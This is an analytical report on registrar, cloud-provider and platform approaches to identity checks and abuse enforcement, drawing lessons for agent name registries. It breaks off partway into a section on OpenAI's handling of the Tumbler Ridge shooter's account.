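Germany's .de registry operator, DENIC, checked no identities before NIS2, according to a comparison of six European registration processes by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale. The comparison found Denmark's process the hardest for someone setting up a fake shop. DENIC's *Information about fake shops* argues that DENIC only registers names and has nothing to do with the content of websites. The Danish operator also refuses to police content, on the same grounds, but considers checking identity part of its job. DENIC's argument justifies not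 judging what a shop sells, but it does little to justify not knowing who registered the name.

Other operators screen the registration itself. Those of .eu, .nl and .be use machine learning to flag suspicious names before they go live. SIDN, which runs .nl, also looks for fake shops after registration, and its detection led to the removal of nearly 4,500 in 2019. Most customers don't have to do anything for this screening, but it catches some fake shops only after they've opened.

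### What attracts phishers

ICANN paid for the most detailed study of why criminals prefer certain registrars. Nosyk and colleagues started with 534,000 web addresses that appeared on three phishing lists between August 2023 and January 2024. To separate domain names that phishers had bought from hijacked ones, the researchers kept only names that were less than 90 days old when listed and that a registrar or registry operator suspended within a month. Matching these with data on prices and services left 14,474 malicious names from 31 registrars, which the researchers compared with about 15,400 apparently harmless names from the same period.

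The researchers also opened accounts and tried to buy names. Of the 31 registrars, 26 sent an email to confirm the address, but only six checked that the phone number worked. Two refused to sell names such as facebook-login-page. Another registrar's name-suggestion tool recommended facebook-login-page.company as suitable for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

Their first statistical model uses 14 features of each combination of registrar and TLD to estimate how many malicious names it attracts. A feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number by *e*^*b*. Checking an email address or phone number before purchase has a coefficient of −1.21, so it is associated with about 70% fewer malicious names (*e*^−1.21 ≈ 0.30).

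| Feature | Associated change in malicious names |
|---|---|
| Automated tools (an API) for opening accounts or registering names | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Each dollar off the ordinary price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |
| Bank transfers accepted | −74% |
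| Free security certificate | −81% |

These are all correlations. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that even the 401% figure doesn't show that API access alone causes abuse. A registrar with an API may attract phishers for other reasons, such as its size, which isn't among the 14 features. The result for free certificates is also hard to explain, since phishers should want them. Only 235 of the malicious names came with the offer of a free certificate, and only 254 with free hosting, so neither can account for much of the abuse.

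The figure for restrictions doesn't measure the effect of identity verification, because it combines 14 kinds of restriction, including rules that reserve a domain ending for one region or profession. This matters because it is the figure that supporters of identity checks are most likely to quote. A restriction could also reduce malicious names by reducing sales to everybody.

The second model deals with this by comparing malicious and harmless names. Restrictions lowered the odds that a name was malicious by only about 19%. If both results were exact, harmless registrations would have fallen by more than half, since 0.37 ÷ 0.81 is about 0.46. This is only a rough indication, because the two models use different data and a domain ending reserved for lawyers would have few registrations anyway. But it casts some doubt on ICANN's statement that these measures didn't appear to deter legitimate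 registrants. Nosyk and colleagues also say that a stricter process may deter some of them.

The evidence on price is easier to believe. Malicious names cost $4.71 on average and harmless ones $8.62, according to ICANN, and nearly half of the malicious ones cost $2 or less. In the second model, each dollar of discount was associated with only a 1.3% increase in the odds that a name was malicious. Phishers need a steady supply of names because blocklists soon make each one useless, so a small saving on each name adds up. M3AAWG (2024), an industry group against online abuse, notes that another study released around the same time also found attackers exploiting cheap, unrestricted bulk registration.

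Fast suspension seemed to make little difference to which registrars phishers used. Suspended names lasted about an hour on average after appearing on a blocklist, whether or not the researchers had reported them. But the sample excludes every name that nobody suspended within a month. A registrar that ignored phishing would appear to have less of it than it did, so the study provides little evidence about whether such registrars attract more phishing.

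### Denmark's identity checks

In November 2017 an analysis for DIFO, the organisation responsible for Denmark's .dk domain, identified 3,075 web shops as probable scams, or 6.73% of active .dk shops. DIFO then tightened its identity checks. By the end of March 2018 the number had fallen by 85% to 475, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* (2018).

According to DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018), Danish customers had to verify their identity by logging in with the national electronic ID. Foreign customers received a risk score based partly on what DIFO had learned from more than 2,000 seized names. Those with no apparent risk got their name at once. Low-risk customers could use the name but had 30 days to prove their identity, and high-risk customers had to do so before using it. DIFO removed 3,816 names for lack of documentation, including names that existing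 customers held. *Increase trust* mentions only four cases in which DIFO rejected documents that someone had sent, so the scammers seem to have abandoned their names rather than forge passports.

DIFO says it had been checking Danish customers against the population and company registers since March 2015. That check shows that a person exists, but an applicant can pass it by entering somebody else's details, so the login requirement was important. An agent registry that only compared a company number with a public list would have the same weakness.

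The fall is large and fast enough that the checks probably caused much of it, but the comparison has no control group. Police were also seizing .dk names, including 516 in the first half of 2016. The shops may also have had very few owners. Petosevic's *75% of Suspected Fake E-Shops Re-Use Popular Domain Names, Reports EUIPO* describes research by the EU's intellectual property office on similar shops in Sweden, Germany, Britain and Spain. According to Securing Industry, the research found that one or a few businesses were probably behind thousands of them. If the same was true in Denmark, the 85% fall could reflect just one or two owners deciding to leave.

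Going by the percentages, there were about 46,000 active .dk shops on both dates, so the number of apparently honest shops must have grown by about 3,000 in four months. Either that growth was real or the second analysis missed some scams.

In 2025, Punktum dk, as the .dk operator is now called, contacted 953 registrants about suspected abuse, when .dk had about 1.3 million names. Danish internet providers had court orders to block 3,578 names, mainly for infringing intellectual property or for gambling, and only seven of those ended in .dk. These are good results for .dk, but they also mean that nearly all the sites the courts ordered blocked used names that Danish identity checks didn't cover.

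Identity checks also gave Punktum dk a simple reason to suspend names. It received 120 complaints in 2025 and suspended 12 names, nine of them because the registrant's contact information was inaccurate. It suspended none of the 17 names reported for typosquatting, the use of a name almost identical to someone else's. The look-alike supplier might have kept its name after a complaint about the name itself, but lost it for giving a false address.

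### Displacement after China tightened .cn

Criminals who leave one TLD may move to another, and the best evidence that they do comes from China. In 2007 and 2008 a .cn name cost one yuan, about 15 US cents, and needed little paperwork, so spammers bought them in bulk. On 14 December 2009 China's registry operator began requiring paper documents and restricting registration by individuals. The lowest price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

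In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked what spammers did next. They collected the domain names advertised in spam between November 2009 and March 2010 and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000. New spam registrations in .cn almost stopped within days. But by mid-January, spam registrations in Russia's .ru had reached the previous .cn level, and the total volume of spam hadn't changed.

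Spammers also kept using .cn names for six weeks after the rules changed, probably because they had stockpiled them. Checks on new customers don't affect names that criminals already own, which is a good argument for Denmark's decision to check existing customers too.

The timing strongly suggests that the new rules drove spammers out of .cn, though registrations had started falling shortly before the announcement. The paperwork and the higher price came at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Liu and colleagues emphasise price because the spammers moved to the next cheapest domain ending.

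Krebs on Security (2010) reported that Russia would introduce a similar policy on 1 April 2010. The policy doesn't seem to have driven the spammers out. According to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*, the security company M86 found that a third of the distinct domain names it saw in spam in August, probably of the same year, ended in .ru. China's success didn't last either. ICANN says that .cn still verifies identities but is among the most abused endings, while .dk also verifies them and reports little abuse. It attributes the difference to how well each policy works in practice and to the wider environment. An outsider therefore can't infer much about the level of abuse from the existence of an identity rule.

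The Chinese rules also hurt honest individuals. Only registered businesses could now get a .cn name, and eWeek reported complaints that this attacked people's freedom online. Spammers had moved to .ru within weeks, but a Chinese blogger who wanted a Chinese name couldn't switch as easily.

Liu and colleagues also studied a registrar that suspended names after they were registered. In September 2010 eNom agreed to take down illegal online pharmacies that the verification company LegitScript identified. The researchers had found 1,223 pharmacy names at eNom in spam. eNom suspended 67% of them, and owners moved another 12% to other registrars before eNom could act. The suspensions took away names that spammers had already paid for and advertised, which the Chinese rules didn't do. But only 9% of the pharmacy names in the study were at eNom, and spammers could register new ones elsewhere.

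The researchers conclude that local measures are unlikely to work and that ICANN would have to impose stricter rules, such as requiring photo ID, worldwide. That would make displacement harder, but it would also require every honest registrant to show identification, and Nosyk and colleagues expect criminals to respond with stolen identities or hijacked websites. Local measures still have some value, because someone who trusts .dk shops is safer if scammers leave .dk, even if the internet as a whole is no safer.

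Moving is slightly harder for the invoice fraudster than for a spammer, who can use any name. The fraudster needs a name that resembles the supplier's, but a different ending or an extra hyphen is usually enough.

### Public records and their redaction

For most of the web's history, anyone could look up a domain name in WHOIS, a public directory, and see the registrant's name, postal address, email address and phone number. They didn't need an account or a reason. Registrants who disliked this could pay for a privacy service that put its own details in the record instead.

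When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, publishing the home addresses of millions of people became legally risky, so ICANN let registrars withhold personal details. Many withheld them for all customers because it is hard to tell which are Europeans or private individuals. A typical record for a domain with a generic ending now shows the registrar, dates, servers and the domain's status, with a form or anonymous address for contacting the owner. In January 2025 ICANN replaced WHOIS with a newer system called RDAP, but people still use the old name.

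Denmark is an exception. Punktum dk publishes the details of .dk registrants unless they have name and address protection.

An investigator who wants hidden details has to ask the registrar, explaining who they are, which data they want and why they are entitled to it. The registrar then weighs the request against the registrant's rights, and ICANN's rules generally give it up to 30 days to reply. In November 2023 ICANN opened a central form, the Registration Data Request Service, initially as a two-year pilot. The service forwards requests to registrars that choose to take part, but it holds no registration data, and each registrar decides for itself whether to disclose the details.

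Security investigators complain that this is far too slow, and a 30-day reply is useless against a phishing site that lasts an hour. Even the 72 hours in Article 28 would usually be too long. Their more serious complaint is that they can no longer connect names to each other. Suppose a fraudster registers 40 look-alike names with the same email address and a bank's investigator finds one. With public records, the investigator could search for the address and find the other 39 before anybody lost money. Now the investigator can't ask about the other names without already knowing they exist.

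There is evidence that this kind of search works. Nosyk and colleagues cite a study that started with a few known malicious names and inferred others from their registration patterns. Of the inferred names, 73% later appeared on blocklists. The method didn't rely only on contact details, and some useful clues, such as shared servers, are still public.

Privacy advocates reply that the old system exposed honest people. A blogger with a stalker, or a dissident with a critical website, had to publish an address, pay to hide it or lie, and marketers and fraudsters collected the data in bulk. Advocates say the system did little to expose criminals, because they gave false details. In three malicious campaigns that researchers studied in .eu, for example, registrants gave combinations of streets and countries that don't exist. Advocates also argue that police can get a court order, and that a trademark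 lawyer shouldn't have easier access to someone's home address than the police do.

Both sides are partly right about false data. An invented address doesn't help locate a criminal, but if it appears on 40 domain names, it links those names to each other. Criminals could already avoid this by hiding their details with WHOIS privacy services, which have since become free. Free WHOIS privacy was available for 96.6% of the malicious names in the INFERMAL data, so many of those records would probably be hidden even if the GDPR had never existed.

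ICANN (2026) counted nine complaints about the disclosure of registration data in May 2026 and 909 about abuse. The small number of disclosure complaints may mean that registrars are handling requests for data well or that investigators have stopped making them, so these figures don't settle the argument.

The proposed check on associated names could restore some of what investigators lost, without publishing anything. The registrar still has the email address and can use it to find the other 39 names if the fraudster bought them all from that registrar. But registrars make money from customers who buy 40 names, which gives them a reason not to search thoroughly, and outsiders can't see how hard they looked.

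Operators of agent registries could learn from this before they have millions of records. Registrars could at least hide old WHOIS entries when the law changed, but hiding entries in the permanent ANS log would be much harder.

### What an ANS entry inherits from the registrar

An agent needs a domain name to get an ANS entry, so its owner, or the platform that hosts it, has already been through a registrar's checks. That could save an agent registry work, but how useful the checks are depends on the domain ending. A .dk registrant has logged in with a national ID or is a foreigner whom the operator considered low-risk or checked, while a .top registrant may have provided only a working email address. Names ending in .top from a single registrar, NameSilo, made up 12% of the malicious names in the INFERMAL data.

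Relying parties can't see most of what the registrar knows. If the invoice fraudster registered the look-alike domain in their own name, a payment agent that looks it up will generally find a redacted record. The domain's age is public and might be a useful warning, but fraudsters can buy old domains. The research on fake shops found that many used lapsed domains with an established reputation, and SIDN says scammers re-registered more than half of suspect .nl names as soon as they became available. ANS would cancel the old agent's registration when its domain changed owners. A rating service that tracked scores by domain would also need to reset the score, or the new owner could inherit it.

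Registrars' checks offer less assurance about agents on shared platforms. If a platform gives each customer an address under its own domain, the registrar has checked only the platform. Abuse of such subdomains is one of the gaps that governments want ICANN to close. Registrars also can't suspend one of these addresses without taking down the rest, whereas an ANS registry could withdraw a single agent's entry. That is a reason to give agent registries their own complaints procedure instead of relying on registrars.

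Hijacked websites are another problem. ANS lets an applicant prove control of a domain through its web server, so an attacker who had broken into the server could get a certificate. The attacker would still need access to the domain's DNS records to complete the registration, and a relying party that checked the certificate against those records should notice if they were missing.

Registrars' suspensions carry over to ANS, as their checks do. When a registrar suspends an agent's domain, other agents can no longer look up the agent's address, and its ANS registration will fail the next domain check. But registrars have to suspend domains only for ICANN's five harms. An agent that sends false invoices without stealing passwords or spreading malware could keep its domain and its ANS entry.

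ANS registration is also meant to be automatic, and in the INFERMAL study automation was the feature associated with the largest increase in malicious names. Honest companies with thousands of agents need automation too, so removing it would be a mistake. ICANN suggests restricting API access to known, vetted customers, and GoDaddy has limited part of its domain API to customers who already have many names or pay for a membership. An agent registry could likewise give new accounts a low registration limit and raise it after some months without trouble. Such a limit would also have slowed the attacks on ClawHub.

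## Cloud providers: customer checks and acceptable-use enforcement

An agent's domain name leads to a server, which often belongs to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. These companies rent computers by the hour to people they have never met. Like registrars, they can cut off a customer after a complaint, but they can act more precisely by switching off one machine and leaving the rest of the customer's business running.

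Cloud providers' rules also cover more than ICANN's five harms. The AWS (2021) acceptable-use policy bans "any illegal or fraudulent activity". The look-alike supplier with the $50,000 invoice would clearly break that rule, but its registrar could argue that a false invoice is not one of ICANN's five harms.

### From sign-up to suspension

Cloud providers do little vetting when a customer signs up. They have no standard set of data to collect before opening an account, according to comments summarised in the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), but they normally ask for an email address and a way to pay. A payment card is a weak identity check because, although a bank has presumably identified the cardholder, a stolen card works until someone notices the theft.

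Providers ask customers for more verification when something looks wrong. Google can suspend a billing account for suspected fraud, and under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* the customer may have to submit documents or enter a verification code to restore the account.

Suppose the payer in the invoice case discovers the fraud and finds that the fake supplier's agent ran on AWS. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* and AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* describe what happens next:

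1. The payer fills in a form, which anyone can do. For suspicious network activity, AWS wants times, addresses and extracts from logs.
2. AWS staff review the report and work out which customer was using the address at the time. Cloud addresses change hands often, so an accurate timestamp matters.
3. AWS emails that customer a notice, which includes the report.
4. The customer fixes the problem or explains why the report is wrong. After 24 hours without a reply, AWS may block the resources or suspend the account, though customers can ask for more time.
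5. If the customer can't or won't stop the abuse, AWS can suspend service. It tries to disable only the machine or file at fault.
6. A customer who disagrees can dispute the report or the suspension by replying to the notice.

This procedure works well when the customer is honest, and many are. Google says, for example, that unauthorised cryptocurrency mining usually follows the theft of a customer's credentials. In the invoice case, though, AWS would be warning the fraudster, who could use the 24 hours to move. Banks must keep their suspicious activity reports secret for this reason. The advantage of the AWS approach is that accused customers can see the complaint and answer it. The payer never learns who the customer is, because AWS doesn't give that information to people who report abuse.

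### When honest customers lose service

Suspension can do a lot of damage. When Google suspends a project, everything running in it stops, and after nine months Google marks the project for deletion. In an emergency, Google can suspend a project without warning.

As of 2024, Google promised to answer appeals against suspensions within two business days. But in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, Google community manager ErikaB (2026) acknowledges that customers sometimes wait up to three weeks, and their own customers may have no service in the meantime. Sending a second appeal can move them to the back of the queue. Many of these suspensions involve suspected hijacking, so some of the customers waiting are victims of the abuse.

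AWS customers may be unable to fix a machine that AWS has blocked, so they have to ask AWS to restore access and promise to fix the machine immediately. One customer commented on the AWS help page that they had spent months replacing servers and writing to support, and had received only generic answers.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Akamai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a notice | 24 hours, with possible extensions | "Promptly" | Depends on the type of abuse |
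| If the customer doesn't answer | May block resources or suspend the account | May suspend the project | Can restrict traffic automatically in some cases |
| How to object | Reply to the notice | Appeal form, which must explain the cause and the remedy | Contest the notice before the deadline |

Akamai runs a content delivery network, which keeps copies of websites on servers around the world so that pages load faster.

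An agent registry could put a warning on a disputed entry while it investigates, as ClawHub does with suspicious skills. This could do less damage than a cloud provider's enforcement, because the agent would keep running and relying parties could decide whether to wait.

### Why most action follows a complaint

Providers could look for fraud themselves, but they generally promise not to inspect what customers store, and customers encrypt much of it. The activity providers can see is often ambiguous, because a security researcher testing a client's network produces much the same traffic as an attacker looking for a way in. Reviewing every customer by hand would also remove the service's main attraction, which is getting a server in minutes.

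EU law doesn't require cloud providers to look for abuse, and Akamai (2026) gives this as its reason for moderating nothing on its own initiative. In the first half of 2025, it counted 13,973 cases that began with a notice. The largest group, 3,381, concerned security weaknesses that customers had left open, which is carelessness more than abuse. Another 2,945 were about copyright and 1,475 about phishing. Authorities in EU countries sent 49 orders in the same period, all for information.

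Akamai took five days on average to act, though it restricts child sexual abuse material immediately. It gives no separate figure for phishing, but five days would be far too slow for sites that do most of their damage within hours. Akamai also notes that blocking its copy of a page leaves the original online, so it mostly passes notices to customers and lets them decide.

Providers look for some kinds of abuse without waiting for a complaint. Google Cloud warns customers about leaked keys and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, both of which can run up large bills that customers may refuse to pay. This suggests that providers look hardest for abuse that costs them money. A false invoice costs a registry nothing, so its operator would have less reason to look for one.

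### The proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. It was worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and move to new servers before investigators can get a court order. Some of these hackers rent through foreign resellers that may not record their customers' identities.

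The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, directed the department to propose identity checks on foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. Both relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. That helps explain why the proposal singled out foreigners, although Americans also commit crimes with rented servers.

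Each provider would have had to write a Customer Identification Program and collect at least:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account.

The department left out national identification numbers as too burdensome. For a company, providers would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, using the same test as US company-ownership law. They could have chosen how to verify this information, with or without documents, as long as they reached a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and offer some remedy to honest customers who failed the check. The requirements would also have applied to free trials.

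American resellers would have had the same duties as the big providers, though they could have adopted a provider's program instead of writing their own. Providers would have been barred from dealing with foreign resellers that didn't run a suitable program, and would have had to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that a reseller wasn't running one. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who used their machines to train AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks.

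The Secretary of Commerce could also have banned or restricted accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country from which many attackers obtained American cloud services. This power resembled FinCEN's power to cut off foreign firms.

The proposal covered content delivery networks and proxy services but left out domain registration, because a registrar doesn't supply computing power or storage. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't have covered an agent registry that only publishes entries.

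### Costs and objections

The department estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mostly because nobody knew how many firms resell cloud services. The low estimate is based on about 25 affected firms, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers.

Both estimates assume that a firm would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year and spend 20 minutes, or about $39 of staff time, on each. That range is implausibly low for the four companies that dominate the market. If one of them opened a million foreign accounts a year, checking them at $39 each would cost about $39 million, although it would surely automate most of the work. Oddly, the department expected firms to spend slightly more on updating their written programs than on checking customers. It had too little data to put a value on the benefits.

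The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition was too broad and that the rule had no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would guarantee compliance. It also argued that providers could reliably identify foreigners only by collecting data from every American customer.

Under the department's proposal, providers would have had to collect basic data from everyone but verify it only for foreigners. Americans would have lost some privacy, and a foreign attacker could still have avoided verification by claiming to be American and giving a stolen American card and address. The department seems to have seen this problem, because it asked whether the data would be enough to tell Americans from foreigners.

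In an earlier consultation, some commenters predicted that skilled attackers would evade any identity check. Others predicted that foreign customers would move to non-American clouds. Honest customers who disliked the checks could have moved as easily as criminals.

The rule seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed, based on a copy collected in March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the main legal basis for the reports on AI training and for much of the scheme for foreign resellers.

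Trump's own 2021 order seems to have survived. A March 2026 White House notice lists it among the measures supporting the national emergency on cyberattacks and mentions no revocation, so the department could still try to finish the identity checks. The checks might even reach some resellers' customers, because the order covers people who sublet cloud services as well as those who rent them directly.

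### Funnull

A case that security researchers exposed in October 2024 shows what such checks would have to catch. Funnull sold content delivery to other businesses, many of them scams. According to Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering*, it rented more than 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft, then pointed its clients' websites at them. This gave the scam sites the good reputation of a major cloud and made them harder to block, because a company that blocked Amazon's addresses would also lose many legitimate services.

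Amazon told Krebs on Security (2025) that it already knew about the addresses and had suspended the accounts it had linked to them. It said the accounts used "fraudulent methods to temporarily acquire infrastructure" and never paid. Amazon was losing money on Funnull and so had a financial incentive to keep it out, but Funnull still got in repeatedly. An identity rule would have added a legal duty to that incentive.

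Silent Push, a security company, says the clouds kept banning Funnull's addresses but couldn't keep up with the new ones. The arithmetic is simple:

working addresses = new addresses per day × days until each is banned

If a criminal network gets 20 addresses a day (an invented figure) and each lasts five days, it always has about 100 in use. Banning them within a day cuts that to 20. A sign-up check that stopped four out of five new accounts would also cut it to 20. A provider can make up for a weak identity check by suspending accounts quickly, at least against criminals who need many servers for a long time. Quick suspension may not stop the invoice fraudster, who needs only one server for an afternoon.

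Funnull was also a reseller, so even if Amazon had known exactly who ran Funnull, it wouldn't have known who ran the websites behind it. The Commerce proposal would have required foreign resellers to check their own customers, but a reseller that makes its living from scams won't check them honestly. Krebs on Security quotes a demand that hosts take back every address from a customer that re-rents them to numerous criminal sites and ban that customer from renting again. That could work against a known company, but less well against one that opens accounts under false names.

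In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, which it linked to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam websites reported to the FBI. Silent Push's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory Warning* quotes the Treasury's figure of over $200 million in reported losses by American victims, an average of more than $150,000 each. The sanctions oblige American companies to refuse Funnull's business, but an account in a false name won't match the sanctions list.

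Agent platforms could create the same problem for registries that resellers like Funnull created for cloud providers. A platform that registers agents for its customers sits between the registry and the people running the agents, so the registry would have to judge the platform by how its agents behaved.

### Hosts that tolerate abuse

Some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints, and criminals pay extra for this "bulletproof" hosting. These hosts once ran their own networks, which other companies could simply block. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais et al., 2017) found that many had started reselling space on ordinary providers' networks, where their customers were mixed in with honest ones. Funnull did much the same with larger clouds.

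Dutch police later seized the databases of one such host, MaxiDed. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) analyzed the data and found that MaxiDed had become a marketplace where merchants resold servers from hundreds of legitimate companies. Pressure on individual suppliers was therefore unlikely to achieve much, because merchants expelled by one could turn to many others.

The same research found that MaxiDed's profit margins were so thin that a small rise in costs might have ruined it. Checks that criminals can evade may still be worthwhile if evading them is expensive enough. Such checks work best against businesses that sell cheap services in bulk, and less well against a fraudster who expects $50,000 from one invoice and can easily afford a bulletproof server.

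### Cloudflare's exceptions

In the cases above, everybody agrees that the provider should drop the customer once the abuse is identified. Cloudflare has had customers whose conduct was vile but not always clearly illegal.

Cloudflare's best-known service protects websites from attacks that would overwhelm their servers. Cloudflare often doesn't host the sites it protects, so it passes complaints to their owners or hosts, and it asks customers to respond within 24 hours. The company has long argued that a provider of basic internet infrastructure shouldn't judge what its customers publish, though it has made three well-known exceptions.

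In August 2017 the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, mocked Heather Heyer, a woman killed while protesting against a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. GoDaddy and Google refused to keep the site's domain name registered. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, then ended the company's protection of the site. He said the final provocation was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly shared its views. He told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw someone off the internet, and that nobody should have that power.

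Two years later, a gunman killed more than 20 people in El Paso, Texas. He had apparently posted a manifesto on 8chan, a message board that other mass killers had used the same year. Prince dropped 8chan, arguing that it was lawless by design even if it had broken no law. He also admitted that the Daily Stormer had quickly found another protector, so dropping it had not removed it from the internet.

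Kiwi Farms was a forum whose users organised harassment campaigns. In August 2022 one of their targets, the Canadian streamer Clara Sorrenti, led a campaign for Cloudflare to drop it. Cloudflare first refused, comparing its protection to a fire service that doesn't ask about the morals of the householder. It added that, after its first two decisions to drop sites, authoritarian governments had increasingly asked it to drop human rights groups, often quoting Cloudflare's own reasons. Three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms, a decision it called dangerous but justified by citing an immediate threat to human life that was growing faster than the police could respond.

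Some critics thought Cloudflare acted far too late against Kiwi Farms, which had been organising harassment for years. They saw no reason for the victims to care about the company's theory of infrastructure. Others thought Cloudflare shouldn't have acted at all. After the Daily Stormer decision, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the methods companies used against neo-Nazis would soon be used against people whose views the group supported.

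Both complaints are reasonable, but the second is more useful for designing a procedure. Cloudflare decided each case under intense public pressure, and its reasons changed from one to the next. Customers couldn't have used those reasons to tell in advance what would get them removed, and no independent body heard appeals. An agent registry could avoid some of these problems by publishing its grounds for removal before it needs them. It would still need someone to handle cases its rules don't cover.

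The evidence on whether enforcement works is mixed. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson tracked Kiwi Farms after Cloudflare and other companies had cut it off. The forum had outages for several weeks and then came back with its activity and traffic down by about half, a reduction that took many companies to achieve.

Identity verification would have made no difference in any of these cases, since the public already knew who ran all three sites. People disagreed about whether Cloudflare should judge its customers' conduct, and a registry that verified every registrant's identity would still have to decide whether to judge registrants' conduct.

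### What the law rewards

How long a provider waits before acting depends partly on the consequences it faces for not acting, which are now quite different in the European Union and the United States.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it has to act quickly or lose that protection. Under the law's notice-and-action rules, anyone can send the company a notice explaining where the material is and why it is illegal. If a careful company could tell from the notice that the material is illegal, without detailed legal study, the company is treated as knowing about it. The company must decide fairly, tell the sender what it decided and give reasons to any customer it restricts. Hosting companies must also tell the police about suspected crimes that threaten life.

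The law forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor customers or search for illegal activity. This protects privacy, since such a duty would require hosts to inspect every customer. It also makes Akamai's policy of waiting for notices lawful.

A registry that publishes what registrants write would probably count as a hosting service. If the payer sent it the false invoice, the real supplier's details and the look-alike domain, the fraud would be fairly obvious and the operator would have to act. A competitor's claim that an agent's description infringes a trademark would be much harder to judge. But the operator might remove that entry too, because wrongly keeping it could lead to a lawsuit, while a mistaken removal would do little more than annoy the registrant. The duty to give reasons somewhat discourages such removals.

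American law generally protects online services from lawsuits over what their users publish, but the protection doesn't extend to copyright, so record companies led by Sony could sue Cox, an internet provider, over customers who shared music illegally. Over two years Cox received at least 163,148 notices of infringement but cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court rejected one of their two theories of liability but agreed that Cox was liable for continuing to serve people it knew were infringing.

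On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Cox, holding that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends its service to be used that way. Continuing to provide the service while knowing about the infringement isn't enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can show intent only by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

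The threat of a $1 billion verdict had given providers a strong reason to disconnect households over unproven accusations. That reason has mostly gone, and so has much of the pressure to act against customers who really were infringing. An older copyright law protects providers that have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but a provider that isn't liable in the first place needs that protection less. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wanted to keep other routes to liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had argued for a similar position.

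The ruling covers copyright, so it wouldn't apply to a claim by the payer who lost $50,000. But it means an American registry could receive thousands of copyright complaints about its agents, ignore nearly all of them and probably owe no damages, provided it hadn't encouraged the infringement or designed its service for infringement. A European registry would risk a lawsuit each time it ignored a clear notice.

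## Reporting users to the authorities: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A provider that cuts off a customer protects its own service, but the customer may still do harm elsewhere. Reporting the customer to the police might prevent that. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence but decided not to tell the police, and about eight months later she killed eight people.

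### What OpenAI decided in 2025

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not refer her because they found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

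OpenAI's staff seem to have disagreed about whether to alert the authorities. A dozen of them debated it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2026) cites. People suing the company claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*), though no court has tested that claim.

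The exact threshold is also unclear. The Standard quotes OpenAI as requiring a "credible or imminent plan", whereas SeekYourSounds quotes "an imminent and credible risk", which matches O'Leary's wording. A credible plan with no date would meet the first test but fail the second.

OpenAI's reason for a high threshold was that an unexpected police visit can itself be distressing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. If the company correctly refers 40 of them and wrongly refers 1 in 100,000 of everyone else, the police will visit about 5,000 harmless people, or 125 for each attacker referred. That might be acceptable if the visits are calm and brief. But if the company wrongly refers 1 in 1,000, the police will have about 500,000 harmless people to visit and may not get to the attackers in time.

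### The shooting and the second account

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Another 27 people were injured.

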